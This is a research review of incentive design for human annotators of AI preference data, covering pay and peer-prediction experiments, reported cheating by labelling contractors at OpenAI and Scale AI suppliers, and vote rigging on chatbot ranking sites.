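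Over many rounds, the weighted average becomes nearly as accurate as the best single annotator, but the guarantee is weak when there are few rounds. For five annotators and 100 rounds, the proof in the 2026 paper allows a squared error of up to 0.27 per round above the best annotator's, while always answering 0.5 would give a total error of only 0.25 per round. The rule did better than this guarantee in simulations, where the most accurate of five annotators had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. However, she was easy to identify because the other four were much less accurate.

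### Evidence that annotators do this

These papers show that annotators can benefit from steering a model, but they offer little evidence that annotators do it. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from voting theory, and Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate it with constructed examples. Hao and Duan mention weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain, supposedly to gain more influence over a combined forecast. Fear of blame for an unexpected downpour could explain this just as well. Hao and Duan also cite studies in which many Mechanical Turk workers lied about their background, experience or devices to qualify for better-paid tasks. Those workers were willing to lie for money, but the studies don't show that annotators lie to change a model.

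A contractor who chose worse answers on purpose comes closer, and that case belongs with other observed cheating in paid labelling.

Steering may be rare in large projects. If Hugo were one of 1,000 annotators, reporting 1.0 instead of 0.9 would move the average by only 0.0001. Many annotators may not know which model their labels will train, or may never use that model. But influence is often less evenly spread. One player supplied more than a tenth of all the labels in *GameLabel-10K*, and a group that coordinated its answers could have a similar effect.

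It would also be hard to tell if steering were common. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a strategic annotator's labels follow exactly the same pattern as those of an honest annotator who holds the preferences the strategic one is faking. No test that uses only the labels can distinguish the two, so a shortage of known cases is weak evidence that steering is rare. Researchers could learn more by assigning annotators a stake in what the trained AI does and counting how many misreport. *Deal or No Deal?* assigned values to its players in a similar way.

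## Controlled experiments on pay, points and motivation

When researchers randomly assign people to different payment schemes, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any consistent difference in their answers probably comes from the pay. Most of these experiments use tasks with known answers, such as finding spelling mistakes that the researchers inserted. They can show whether pay makes people more careful, but only a few experiments test whether it makes them more sincere.

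### Paying more and paying for accuracy

Mason and Watts published an early experiment on online workers in 2009. Watts very probably described the same study in a lecture reported by the Penn Gazette, a university magazine. Workers had to put traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, in chronological order. The researchers assigned each worker to one of three pay grades without telling them. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts's explanation was that people who earned more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than the others.

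In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that most made little difference. Workers did best when their pay depended on how well they predicted one another's answers. This may encourage careful thought about questions with a right answer, but on matters of taste, workers would earn more by reporting what they think the majority likes rather than what they like themselves.

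Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that money can improve quality after all. They offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Once workers had accepted the job, some learned that everyone would get an extra dollar. Others learned that they would get the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus. In each group, some workers also read that finding a single mistake would guarantee them the 50 cents. Compared with workers who had neither a bonus nor a guarantee, the groups differed by roughly these numbers of mistakes found:

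| | No guarantee | 50 cents guaranteed for one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | no clear difference from +1.3 |

The two bonuses worked equally well, but the conditional one was cheaper because just under half of the workers earned it. It cost about 36 cents per extra mistake found, compared with about 77 cents for the bonus paid to everyone.

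The guarantee lowered quality by about as much as a $1 bonus raised it. Employers on Mechanical Turk can reject a worker's submission, and the worker then earns nothing and gets a lower approval rating, which can shut them out of future jobs. Workers without the guarantee apparently tried to do well enough to avoid rejection.

Ho and colleagues extend the principal–agent model to account for this:

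worker's gain = base pay × P(work accepted) + bonus × P(bonus earned) − effort

Workers guess both probabilities themselves, and neither falls as quality rises. Higher base pay can therefore make workers more careful if they fear losing it. Ho and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments missed this effect because the tasks were easy, or because instructions and tutorials had already given workers an idea of what was good enough.

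A low, explicit target can remove the worry just as a guarantee does. In a follow-up with 585 workers, some had to find five mistakes to earn the dollar bonus, and the rest had to find 25%, 75% or 100% of the mistakes that others found. The 25% and 75% targets raised the number of mistakes found by 1.1 and 1.2 respectively, although the 25% result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 100% target brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

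The article had 20 mistakes, so 25% could never be more than five. Yet workers with a target of "five" found 1.9 fewer mistakes than those with a target of "25%". By subtraction, they also found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. Workers who didn't know the total may have thought that 25% meant more than five. The result fits Liu and colleagues' model, which predicts that annotators take only as much care as the pass mark requires. It is also a reason not to tell annotators exactly how many test questions they have to get right.

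Small bonuses did little. Ho and colleagues also varied the reward for reaching the 75% target between 5 cents, 50 cents and a dollar, and estimated that each extra dollar led workers to find 1.4 more mistakes. Most of the gain came before the bonus got very large. The weak effect of small bonuses helps to explain why Shaw and colleagues got weak results from bonuses of 3 cents on base pay of 30 cents. Yin and colleagues saw no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents on a task that paid 1 cent, perhaps because even 4 cents was enough to get people's full effort. Their experiment had no group without a bonus for comparison.

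A tiny bonus can be worse than none. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly for a very small payment than for no payment, and more for a larger one.

### Tasks where effort makes little difference

Ho and colleagues then asked workers to decide whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical, and assigned 200 people to each of four pay schemes. Adding an unconditional dollar to the 50-cent base improved accuracy. It made no clear difference whether workers learned about the dollar before or after accepting the job, so they probably weren't trying harder out of gratitude for a surprise. A dollar that depended on getting 80% of the pairs right improved accuracy more than either version of the unconditional dollar, a stronger result for conditional pay than in the proofreading experiment.

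In two other tasks, a $1 bonus made no clear difference. In the first, 220 workers copied out handwriting. Those without a bonus already got 95% of the words right, so there was little room for improvement. In the second, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with strong accents. Those without a bonus got only 75% of the words right, which left plenty of room for improvement, but no version of the bonus helped. Extra pay may not help people make out words they can't understand.

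Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people do it better if they try harder. Among proofreaders without a bonus, each extra minute spent was associated with finding 0.42 more mistakes, whereas time and accuracy were unrelated in the two transcription tasks. The evidence is correlational and covers only four tasks, and slow workers may just be more conscientious. But the conclusion agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's earlier review of 74 papers, which found that performance pay improved results in laboratory tasks where effort helps.

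They advise running a small trial with flat pay to check whether people who take longer do better work. Someone collecting preferences can't check this directly, because preferences have no correct answer to score against. They could instead show some pairs twice and check whether people who take longer contradict themselves less. Extra effort probably improves comparisons of two long chatbot replies, because a hurried reader will miss errors. It probably doesn't improve a choice between two pictures for the prettier one once someone has looked at both properly, so a bonus would help little there.

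### Peer prediction with real players

Ho and colleagues could count the mistakes because they had inserted the mistakes themselves. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) used a similar method to test peer prediction in *Trick or Treat*. They gave each player a private piece of information, so they knew who was telling the truth.

In the experiment, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each round, the group visited one of two kinds of house, chosen at random. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player saw only their own sweet, then told a clown which sweet they had received. The clown paid them according to what everyone claimed. Those under the peer prediction rules played in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of what the others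 had claimed in earlier rounds.

One of the rules paid a player by comparing their claim with that of one randomly chosen partner:

| | Partner claims M&M's | Partner claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who receives M&M's can infer that the house probably gives out a lot of them, and that a partner has a 59% chance of having received them too. If everyone else is honest, this player earns 92 cents on average by telling the truth and 67 cents by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, as the theory requires, but it pays 91 cents a round overall, while players would each earn $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's.

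As the players found this out, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they received rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. Only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

Gao and colleagues then tried three other peer prediction rules, with these results:

| Rule | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching a partner, $0.10 otherwise | 36% | under 4% |
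| Four players, and anyone can gain by breaking away from a unanimous answer | under 5% | 0% |
| Four players, with $0.15 each for a unanimous fixed answer and $0.50 on average for honesty | under 2% | 0% |

Output agreement was the rule that simply paid players for matching. Groups that settled on a fixed answer chose gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet (55%), and some players said afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

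The four-player rules made the fixed answers hard to reach or unprofitable, but they didn't make players honest. When breaking away from a unanimous answer paid more, over half of players answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what else to do. Only 20% were honest throughout under that rule, and 16% under the rule that paid $0.15 for unanimity.

A final group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds were honest in every round, although they had nothing to gain by it.

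These results are consistent with the proofs that honesty is one equilibrium and that uninformative equilibria also exist. But they count against the hope of Miller and colleagues that people would settle on the honest equilibrium because they can't easily communicate or because they prefer not to lie. The players could communicate only through their claims, and they still managed to coordinate on an equilibrium that wasn't honest.

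Several features of the experiment made honesty unusually hard to sustain. Players kept the same partners, whereas an annotator may have a different unseen peer for every item. Players also read in the instructions that they could claim either sweet and that nobody could check, which was included because Mechanical Turk workers tend to expect punishment for misreporting. Participants on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pay.

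More importantly, honesty took no effort because players already knew which sweet they had. The payment rule couldn't make them work harder and could only distract them. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful where honest reporting takes much more effort than gaming the rule, such as when raters have to read two long replies. The experiment also didn't test the later rules that subtract chance agreement, under which always claiming M&M's would earn nothing.

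### A survey in which people had something to hide

Gao and colleagues know of one earlier experiment designed to evaluate a peer prediction rule, run by John and colleagues in 2012. The experimenters asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, and used Prelec's Bayesian truth serum to encourage some of them to be honest. Those psychologists admitted to more misconduct than the control group did.

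Nobody could check the admissions, but more of them probably means more honesty, since few researchers would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed. That reasoning depends on knowing which way people are likely to lie. If a payment rule makes more annotators say they prefer reply A, we can't tell whether they have become more or less honest.

Peer prediction looks much better in the psychologists' study than in the Halloween game, for several possible reasons. The psychologists had a real motive to lie, so the rule had something to correct. They also had no repeated rounds to learn what paid best. And the truth serum's formula is so complicated that respondents can hardly calculate which lie would pay, so they may mainly learn from the researchers that honesty pays.

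### Explaining the incentive can make reports worse

If people are honest mainly because researchers tell them that honesty pays, showing them the actual incentives might not help. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on University of Pittsburgh students using the binarized scoring rule, a widely used method for getting people to state a probability honestly. The rule pays people in lottery chances, an approach Zhang and colleagues also considered for peer prediction.

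Each student saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that a random draw would select the red one. She then had to report that probability. If she reported q, her chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn turned out to be red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true probability was 80%, her options included these:

| Report | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance |
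|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Reporting the true probability gives the best overall chance of winning. But someone who looks at the middle columns may notice that a report of 70% gives up only 5 percentage points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. That looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The mistake also costs only 8 cents on average, because it lowers the overall chance of winning the $8 prize by one percentage point.

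Danz and colleagues assigned students to see different amounts of this information, aiming for about 60 students per version. Those who saw the numbers often misreported the true probability, usually as closer to 50%. Those who saw no numbers made substantially fewer false reports, and their errors had no consistent direction. Since the students who saw no numbers clearly understood the question, the incentives themselves seem to have distorted the others' reports. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the pull towards 50%, but false reports remained common.

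One version gave students no numbers in advance but told them after each round which lotteries they had earned. Their reports were at first as accurate as those of students who never saw any numbers, but over the rounds they became as inaccurate as those of students who had seen everything. Keeping the formula out of the instructions is therefore not enough, because annotators who work for weeks and see what they earn may learn to misreport in the same way.

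In another version, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and let students choose between pairs of lotteries. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. This contradicts the assumption that people maximise that chance, which is what makes the rule truthful in theory. Zhang and colleagues' lotteries depend on the same assumption.

Reports that lean towards 50% would also distort a reward model. Suppose an annotator is 99% sure that most people would prefer reply A but reports 89%, which lowers her chance of winning by only one percentage point. A Bradley–Terry model would then fit a gap of 2.09 between the two replies' scores instead of 4.60. Danz and colleagues found that such distortions can change a study's conclusions. When they repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, they replicated its finding that men are more overconfident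 than women, but only when participants did not see the numbers behind the incentives.

### Getting what you choose

Researchers can also attach consequences to people's stated preferences by giving them what they choose. In conjoint analysis, market researchers estimate how much people value each feature of a product by asking them to choose repeatedly between versions with different features and prices. The choices are usually hypothetical, so respondents lose nothing by choosing carelessly or claiming to prefer something more impressive.

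*Incentive-Aligned Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) reports a field experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Some diners made hypothetical choices between dinner specials, while others knew they would get a meal based on their choices. Models based on the choices with real consequences better predicted what people chose in a further decision. A second experiment, with snacks, gave the same result.

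This approach doesn't need an answer key or a peer's answer to compare against, and it works for people with unusual tastes. Suppose picture A is worth 10 cents more to Clara than picture B, and she will receive whichever one she chooses. If she chooses B, she loses 10 cents' worth of value even if everyone else prefers B, whereas under output agreement she gained by choosing B.

The incentive to choose honestly gets weaker as the number of choices grows. If Clara makes 20 choices and the researchers honour one at random, lying about any one of them costs her only half a cent on average. That may still be enough to keep her honest, because choosing honestly is also easiest.

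Anyone collecting chatbot comparisons could let annotators ask a question they need answered, then continue the conversation with the model whose reply they preferred. This would reward annotators for judging which reply is more useful to them. It would give them little incentive to judge carefully when a reply is meant for someone else, such as medical advice for a stranger, because the reply doesn't affect them. Their choices would also reflect what they want at the time, which may be flattery.

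### Whether payment spoils motivation

Even a well-designed payment may do harm if it makes people stop caring about the task. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that AI developers depend too heavily on pay. They judge data quality by how "natural" the data is, meaning how closely it reflects what people do in ordinary life. Contributors to Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit write without pay because they find it interesting or like being part of a community.

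Santy and colleagues argue that rewards on paid platforms gradually displace workers' interest in the task itself. The platform responds with more rewards and tighter control, and workers look for shortcuts, such as letting a chatbot do the task. Splitting the work into tasks of a few seconds makes this worse, because workers lose sight of its purpose. They cite research, including Mason and Watts's, that supports paying for a quota of work rather than by the piece.

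The main experiment behind the argument is a 1973 study by Lepper and colleagues of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. The researchers promised some children a reward for drawing, surprised others with one, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when there was no reward, the children who had been promised one spent less time drawing than the others. Their drawings had also received slightly lower ratings for quality. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. One explanation is that people work out what they like from what they do, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason. Another is that a promised reward makes a free choice feel like an obligation.

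The surprise reward did no such damage, so Santy and colleagues suggest thanking or compensating contributors afterwards without promising them anything. This would be hard to keep up, since people who were paid by surprise once will probably expect payment the next time.

The children had liked drawing to begin with, and they lost interest after the rewards stopped. Few paid annotators would compare chatbot replies for fun, and their employers don't intend to stop paying them, so the finding is less relevant to them than to a project that adds prizes to a game people already play. Picture This, for instance, offered T-shirts and music, and might have lost players who came for the fun if the prizes had ended.

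The lower quality of the children's drawings would matter more to an annotation company, but the experiments on adults suggest that pay can improve quality. Ho and colleagues' workers found more mistakes and judged more images correctly when they could earn more. The jobs were short, though, averaging about nine minutes in the image task, and Santy and colleagues predict a gradual decline over months. None of the pay experiments described here lasted long enough to test that prediction. Comparing Wikipedia with Mechanical Turk doesn't settle the question either, because different people do different work on each.

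The Halloween game supports part of the argument. Most people reported honestly for flat pay, and far fewer did when their pay depended on what they reported. But flat pay is also an outside reward, so the drop in honesty seems to have come from giving people a reason to report strategically, rather than from paying them.

That complicates the other half of Santy and colleagues' proposal, that games are a promising source of natural data. They point out that people play voluntarily and for long periods, and that games can capture data that is hard to buy, such as real conversation between players building something together in *Minecraft*. They also acknowledge that machine learning researchers rarely know how to design an enjoyable game, and that a game will attract some groups of people more than others. They know of no game that has kept collecting data for machine learning over the long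 term, although citizen science projects such as Zooniverse and the protein-folding game Foldit have lasted.

Players can enjoy a game and still give insincere answers. The ESP Game's unpaid players kept playing because they enjoyed it, but the rules pushed them towards obvious words. A game produces natural data about preferences only if players do well by following their own preferences, as when they design a house they want to look at.

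Points and leaderboards can also act much like wages. *Towards Understanding the Effects of Individual Gamification Elements on Intrinsic Motivation and Performance* reports a 2017 experiment in which Mekler and colleagues asked people to tag images and gave some of them points, levels or a leaderboard. All three led people to produce more tags than the control group, but not better ones. People's own interest in the task showed no clear change. Mason and Watts had already found that money increased the amount of work people did but not its quality.

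### Trials with people who judge AI outputs

These experiments used photographs, spelling mistakes, sweets and dinners, so their results may not fully apply to people who compare chatbot replies. The Prolific experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* was closer to that task because its annotators judged real pairs of replies, but it offered every annotator the same bonus.

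A better trial would need a way to tell whether one payment scheme had produced better preference labels than another. Without true labels for comparison, researchers might judge each scheme by the performance of a model trained on its labels. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's performance reflects everyone's labels at once, is known late and varies for other reasons. To use this measure, researchers would have to assign whole groups of annotators to each payment scheme and train a separate model on each group's labels. Twenty models would then provide only twenty observations, even if they were trained on many thousands of comparisons.

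Measuring whether annotators contradict themselves would be much cheaper and would show whether a bonus reduces random answers, but it would miss consistent dishonesty, such as claiming M&M's every time. Researchers could detect that in a chatbot experiment by telling each annotator whose preferences to represent, such as those of a beginner who wants short answers without jargon. They would then know which reply an honest annotator should usually choose, and could see whether a payment scheme led people to choose the popular reply instead.

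## Cheating observed in paid labelling and public voting

Most of what the public knows about cheating in commercial labelling comes from journalists, who rely on leaked documents and anonymous workers. Their most detailed recent reports are about OpenAI.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. The article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, must not use AI themselves. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using it. Another contractor's account, discussed below, concerned deliberate sabotage.

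Some of this work involves labelling other people's goals. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Each contractor reads what the user typed, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several replies. The dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a summary of the user's past requests.

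In the second stage, nobody asks the user whether the summary is right, which is the same verification problem that Strohmaier and colleagues found in the AOL log. If the contractor pastes the conversation into a chatbot, the recorded goal is the chatbot's guess at what the user wanted, and a model trained on it learns to interpret people the way that chatbot does.

The instructions tell reviewers to detect AI use by eye. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, which the instructions call unreliable, nor may they use AI translation or the writing assistant Grammarly. Signs of AI use include repeated words, too many dashes and work that arrives very quickly, but reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not disclose their reasons, since a contractor who knows the signs can avoid them.

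That secrecy hurts honest workers, because a fast contractor who likes dashes can't easily answer an accusation that nobody will explain. Contractors also post examples in chat channels and ask one another whether they are AI-generated. One told Cox that "usually the answer is yes", but the people answering don't know either.

Most of these signs appear only in writing, such as summaries and critiques, because a click on "reply A is better" has no style. If someone wrote the critiques themselves and copied only the ratings from a chatbot, reviewers would have little evidence except speed, and the person could hide that by waiting a few minutes before clicking.

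Two of Cox's contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits people for AI training. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. These tools don't necessarily conflict with the reviewers' ban on detectors, because a company can monitor people's screens or timing without running their text through a detector. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

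One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

### A contractor who picked the worse reply

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, said they sometimes chose replies at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately chose the worst reply to sabotage the model. This is the closest reported case to strategic misreporting, although the theory assumes that annotators want an AI that suits them better, and this contractor wanted to make the AI worse for everybody.

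The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating replies, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose 90% of careful annotators prefer reply A. If one annotator in 100 always picks B, the fitted gap between the two replies falls from 2.20 to 2.10. If ten in 100 always pick B, it falls to 1.45. If those ten chose at random instead, it would fall only to 1.82.

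Planted test questions would catch either habit fairly quickly, but repeated pairs would expose only the random clicking. The contractor's account is our only evidence for any of this, and someone who dislikes the job may exaggerate the damage they did.

### What workers told New Scientist

In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews with workers who had used chatbots to complete AI training tasks against the rules. HuffPost Greece gives a detailed account of the interviews. A worker the magazine called Alice said that the practice was very widespread and that every company she had worked for had clear rules against it. She thought the companies cared about catching people but couldn't stop them. Anyone who knows the usual signs of AI writing can tell the chatbot to avoid them, so in her view only careless people get caught.

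Another worker, Bob, used AI illicitly on Outlier, a labelling platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier then promoted him to a role catching others who did the same. The platform used a program called Hubstaff to take screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, according to quotations from the article in a forum thread started by Infrapink. Bob checked the screenshots for chatbots in other browser tabs or minimised windows. Some workers had desktop folders whose names revealed that they were using AI.

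Screenshots avoid having to recognise AI by its style, which is difficult, and they would work for ratings as well as writing. They are easy to evade, though, because they can't show a second device. One reader in the forum thread proposed pointing a camera at the work screen and running the chatbot on another machine. Workers also have to let an employer's program capture whatever is on their screen.

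Bob's promotion suggests that Outlier either missed his use of AI or didn't mind it. He said managers wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. A former cheat knows what to look for, but may be reluctant to punish others for what he did himself. A platform that promotes people who produce a lot of acceptable work may promote cheats more often than honest workers, because chatbots help cheats produce more.

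The worker called Carol began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income over a mistake. After that, she found it easier to put everything through the chatbot. Many of her projects involved inventing scenarios, so she used one model to help write each scenario and another to help make the accompanying files.

Researchers have found that models can deteriorate badly when they train on AI-written text, an effect known as model collapse. HuffPost Greece also reports that Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham considers this a worst case that probably isn't happening in practice, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it.

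His argument concerns text, and a small share of honest labels wouldn't rescue a reward model in the same way. In the example above, suppose 30 of 100 annotators copy a chatbot that prefers B. The other 70 give A 63 votes, so A leads 63 to 37 and the fitted gap is 0.53. If those 30 flipped coins instead, the gap would be 1.27. If the chatbot prefers A, copying widens the gap to 2.59, which makes people look more united than they are. If 90% of annotators copied the chatbot, its preference would decide the result.

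### Spam in a Scale AI project for Google

An earlier case involved cruder cheating on a larger scale. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. obtained internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that trained Google's AI systems. Landymore summarises the findings, which cover March 2023 to April 2024, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts, but according to the documents, it received a large amount of "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

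Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to track them down. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. A former manager at Remotasks, another of Scale's platforms, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether workers had them. The manager also recalled that another team once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team, where they spammed every task.

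Scale's staff responded with memos that called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This would have punished honest workers in those countries and done little to stop people who could disguise their location. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through the AI-text detector ZeroGPT, whereas the 2026 OpenAI reviewers' document forbids using detectors.

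A Scale spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that the story was full of inaccuracies. He told Inc. that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". In that statement he disputed that customers received spam, but not that people submitted it. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Inc. wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether workers without the right credentials had muddied Google's data. Answering it would require comparing what the spammers submitted with what Google received.

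Poor vetting explains some of the Bulba spam, but platforms also seek out people with real skills. A recruiter approached the journalist who wrote De Groene Amsterdammer's *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!* (2025) on LinkedIn because Outlier wanted talented writers with excellent Dutch. Checking qualifications would keep out people who can't do a task, but a qualified person could still hand it to a chatbot.

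### Pay, insecurity and fear of mistakes

Alice blamed the companies for the cheating. She said they paid starvation wages to struggling people, employed them for as little time as possible, and dropped them when projects ended without warning. She argued that the companies should offer good contracts if they wanted good data.

Other reporting supports parts of her description. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found Outlier advertisements in the United Kingdom that offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour. The advertisements said rates might be even lower while workers learned a project or during "project overtime phases". Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, based on internal correspondence and interviews with five current and former contractors, describes pay cuts, long unpaid training sessions and a shrinking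 supply of work at Outlier. AFP reports that Remotasks workers might not get paid at all, and that the platform paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours, though this can hardly have been a typical rate.

Piece rates make cheating more attractive because workers earn more per hour by finishing faster. If a task pays $2, someone who spends 20 minutes on it earns $6 an hour, while someone who gets a chatbot to do it in four minutes earns $30. An hourly wage removes this temptation, unless the rate falls once a task has taken longer than the platform allows, which is probably what an "overtime phase" means.

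Insecure contracts weaken the threat of dismissal. Suppose using a chatbot saves a worker $20 worth of effort a day but carries a 1% daily chance of being caught and dismissed. If keeping the job is worth another $5,000 to her, the risk costs her $50 a day on average, so she does better to work honestly. If the project is about to end and only $500 is at stake, the risk costs her $5 a day and she gains by cheating. A company that dismisses honest workers without warning also weakens the deterrent somewhat, because keeping the job is worth less to workers who may lose it anyway.

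Carol's account shows that strict penalties can have the same effect. Suppose her own mistakes would give her a 10% chance of removal each month. Checking her work with a chatbot cuts that to 2% but adds a 3% chance of removal for using AI, so breaking the rule halves her overall risk. A company could reduce this incentive by treating mistakes more leniently, or by giving workers a permitted way to check their work against the guidelines. In the proofreading experiment of Ho and colleagues, fear of rejection made people more careful, but those workers had no chatbot to use.

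Low pay can't explain all the cheating. International Business Times Australia mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some Project Lily assignments, and AFP found Outlier advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in fields such as biology. The contractors who lost work at OpenAI's suppliers may not have earned that much, but tedium seems to have mattered to the one who "felt no joy" in the job, and higher pay would not have made the tasks more interesting.

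Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* cites an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers, in which nearly 75% rated their satisfaction at 4 or 5 out of 5 and over 80% rated the flexibility as highly. It also mentions round-the-clock support staff and an anonymous complaints hotline. Scale ran the survey itself, and people who had already left in frustration were presumably less likely to answer. But the survey reached far more people than any of the journalists did, and some workers may accept lower pay in exchange for choosing their hours.

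Some labellers don't appear in a platform's records. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts registered in Europe and the United States, where tasks may pay better. The account owner hires someone in another country to do the labelling, and the two split the wage. AlgorithmWatch followed a Facebook post to a WhatsApp group named after Remotasks, though nothing indicated that the platform was officially connected to the group.

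A hidden worker may label carefully, and may have more reason to do so than the account's owner, who only wants the money. But the developer might then record a Kenyan resident's preferences as those of a German annotator, for example. Shared accounts also undermine checks that track each annotator over time. If two careful people with different tastes use one account, they may contradict each other on repeated pairs, and the company could wrongly conclude that a single careless worker is using it.

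### Why the reports don't give a rate

One of Cox's sources said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". The percentage of workers who cheat is hard to estimate from this. Suppose a company with 10,000 contractors has removed 200 of them for using AI. If it catches half of the people who cheat and never accuses anyone falsely, 400 people cheated, or 4% of the workforce. If it catches only one in 20, 4,000 did. If reviewers wrongly accuse 2% of honest workers, all 200 could be innocent.

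More interviews wouldn't solve this. 404 Media's articles invite prompt reviewers to get in touch, and people with a grievance or a good story are more likely to reply than people who quietly did their work. Alice's impression that cheating is widespread may come partly from knowing others who cheat. People who still depend on the work have good reason not to confess, even anonymously, which creates a bias in the other direction. If Alice is right about who gets caught, the dismissals are evidence mostly about people who were bad at hiding their cheating.

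The next section covers other ways researchers have measured chatbot use among online workers, and the accuracy of detectors. A company could also learn more about cheating from its own records by auditing a random sample of contractors more closely than usual, instead of only those who look suspicious. Outsiders would benefit only if the company published the result, and few companies would want their customers to read it.

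### Public votes on chatbots

Some websites collect preference comparisons from anyone who wants to use a chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models. The answers are free and don't depend on the vote, so an ordinary visitor has little to gain by lying and little reason to read closely.

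The company Yupp also paid its voters. When Yupp launched in June 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users earned credits for their feedback, and more credits for better feedback. They spent the credits on questions to AI models and could exchange them for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. Failory explains that each choice between answers produced preference data, which Yupp expected AI laboratories to value.

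Yupp's users had a good reason to ask real questions, because they got answers from several models at once. But users who had run out of credits also had a reason to rate answers they hadn't read. Once credits were worth money, users could have profited from questions whose answers they didn't care about, if a rating earned more than the question cost. Yupp asked people to explain their choices, which would discourage idle clicking, but a chatbot can write the explanation.

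Yupp shut down after announcing its closure in March 2026, less than a year after launching, according to techx24's *Yupp shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto’s Chris Dixon* (2026). It had offered free comparisons of about 800 models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Arena was still ranking models in 2026 with the Bradley–Terry model, rescaling the scores to look like chess ratings.

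### How few votes can change a ranking

Developers have the strongest motive to cheat on a ranking site, since they may want their own model to rank higher. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from Arena to test how many dishonest votes this would take. Hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's position.

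That small fraction can still affect a model's rank because the votes are spread over more than 190 models. If every model appeared equally often, each would have taken part in about 18,000 of the 1.7 million contests. For a model that wins half of its contests against equal opponents, another 300 wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 50.8%. That is worth about six points on a chess-style scale where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. Six points can move a model past several rivals if their scores are close together, but otherwise may not change its rank.

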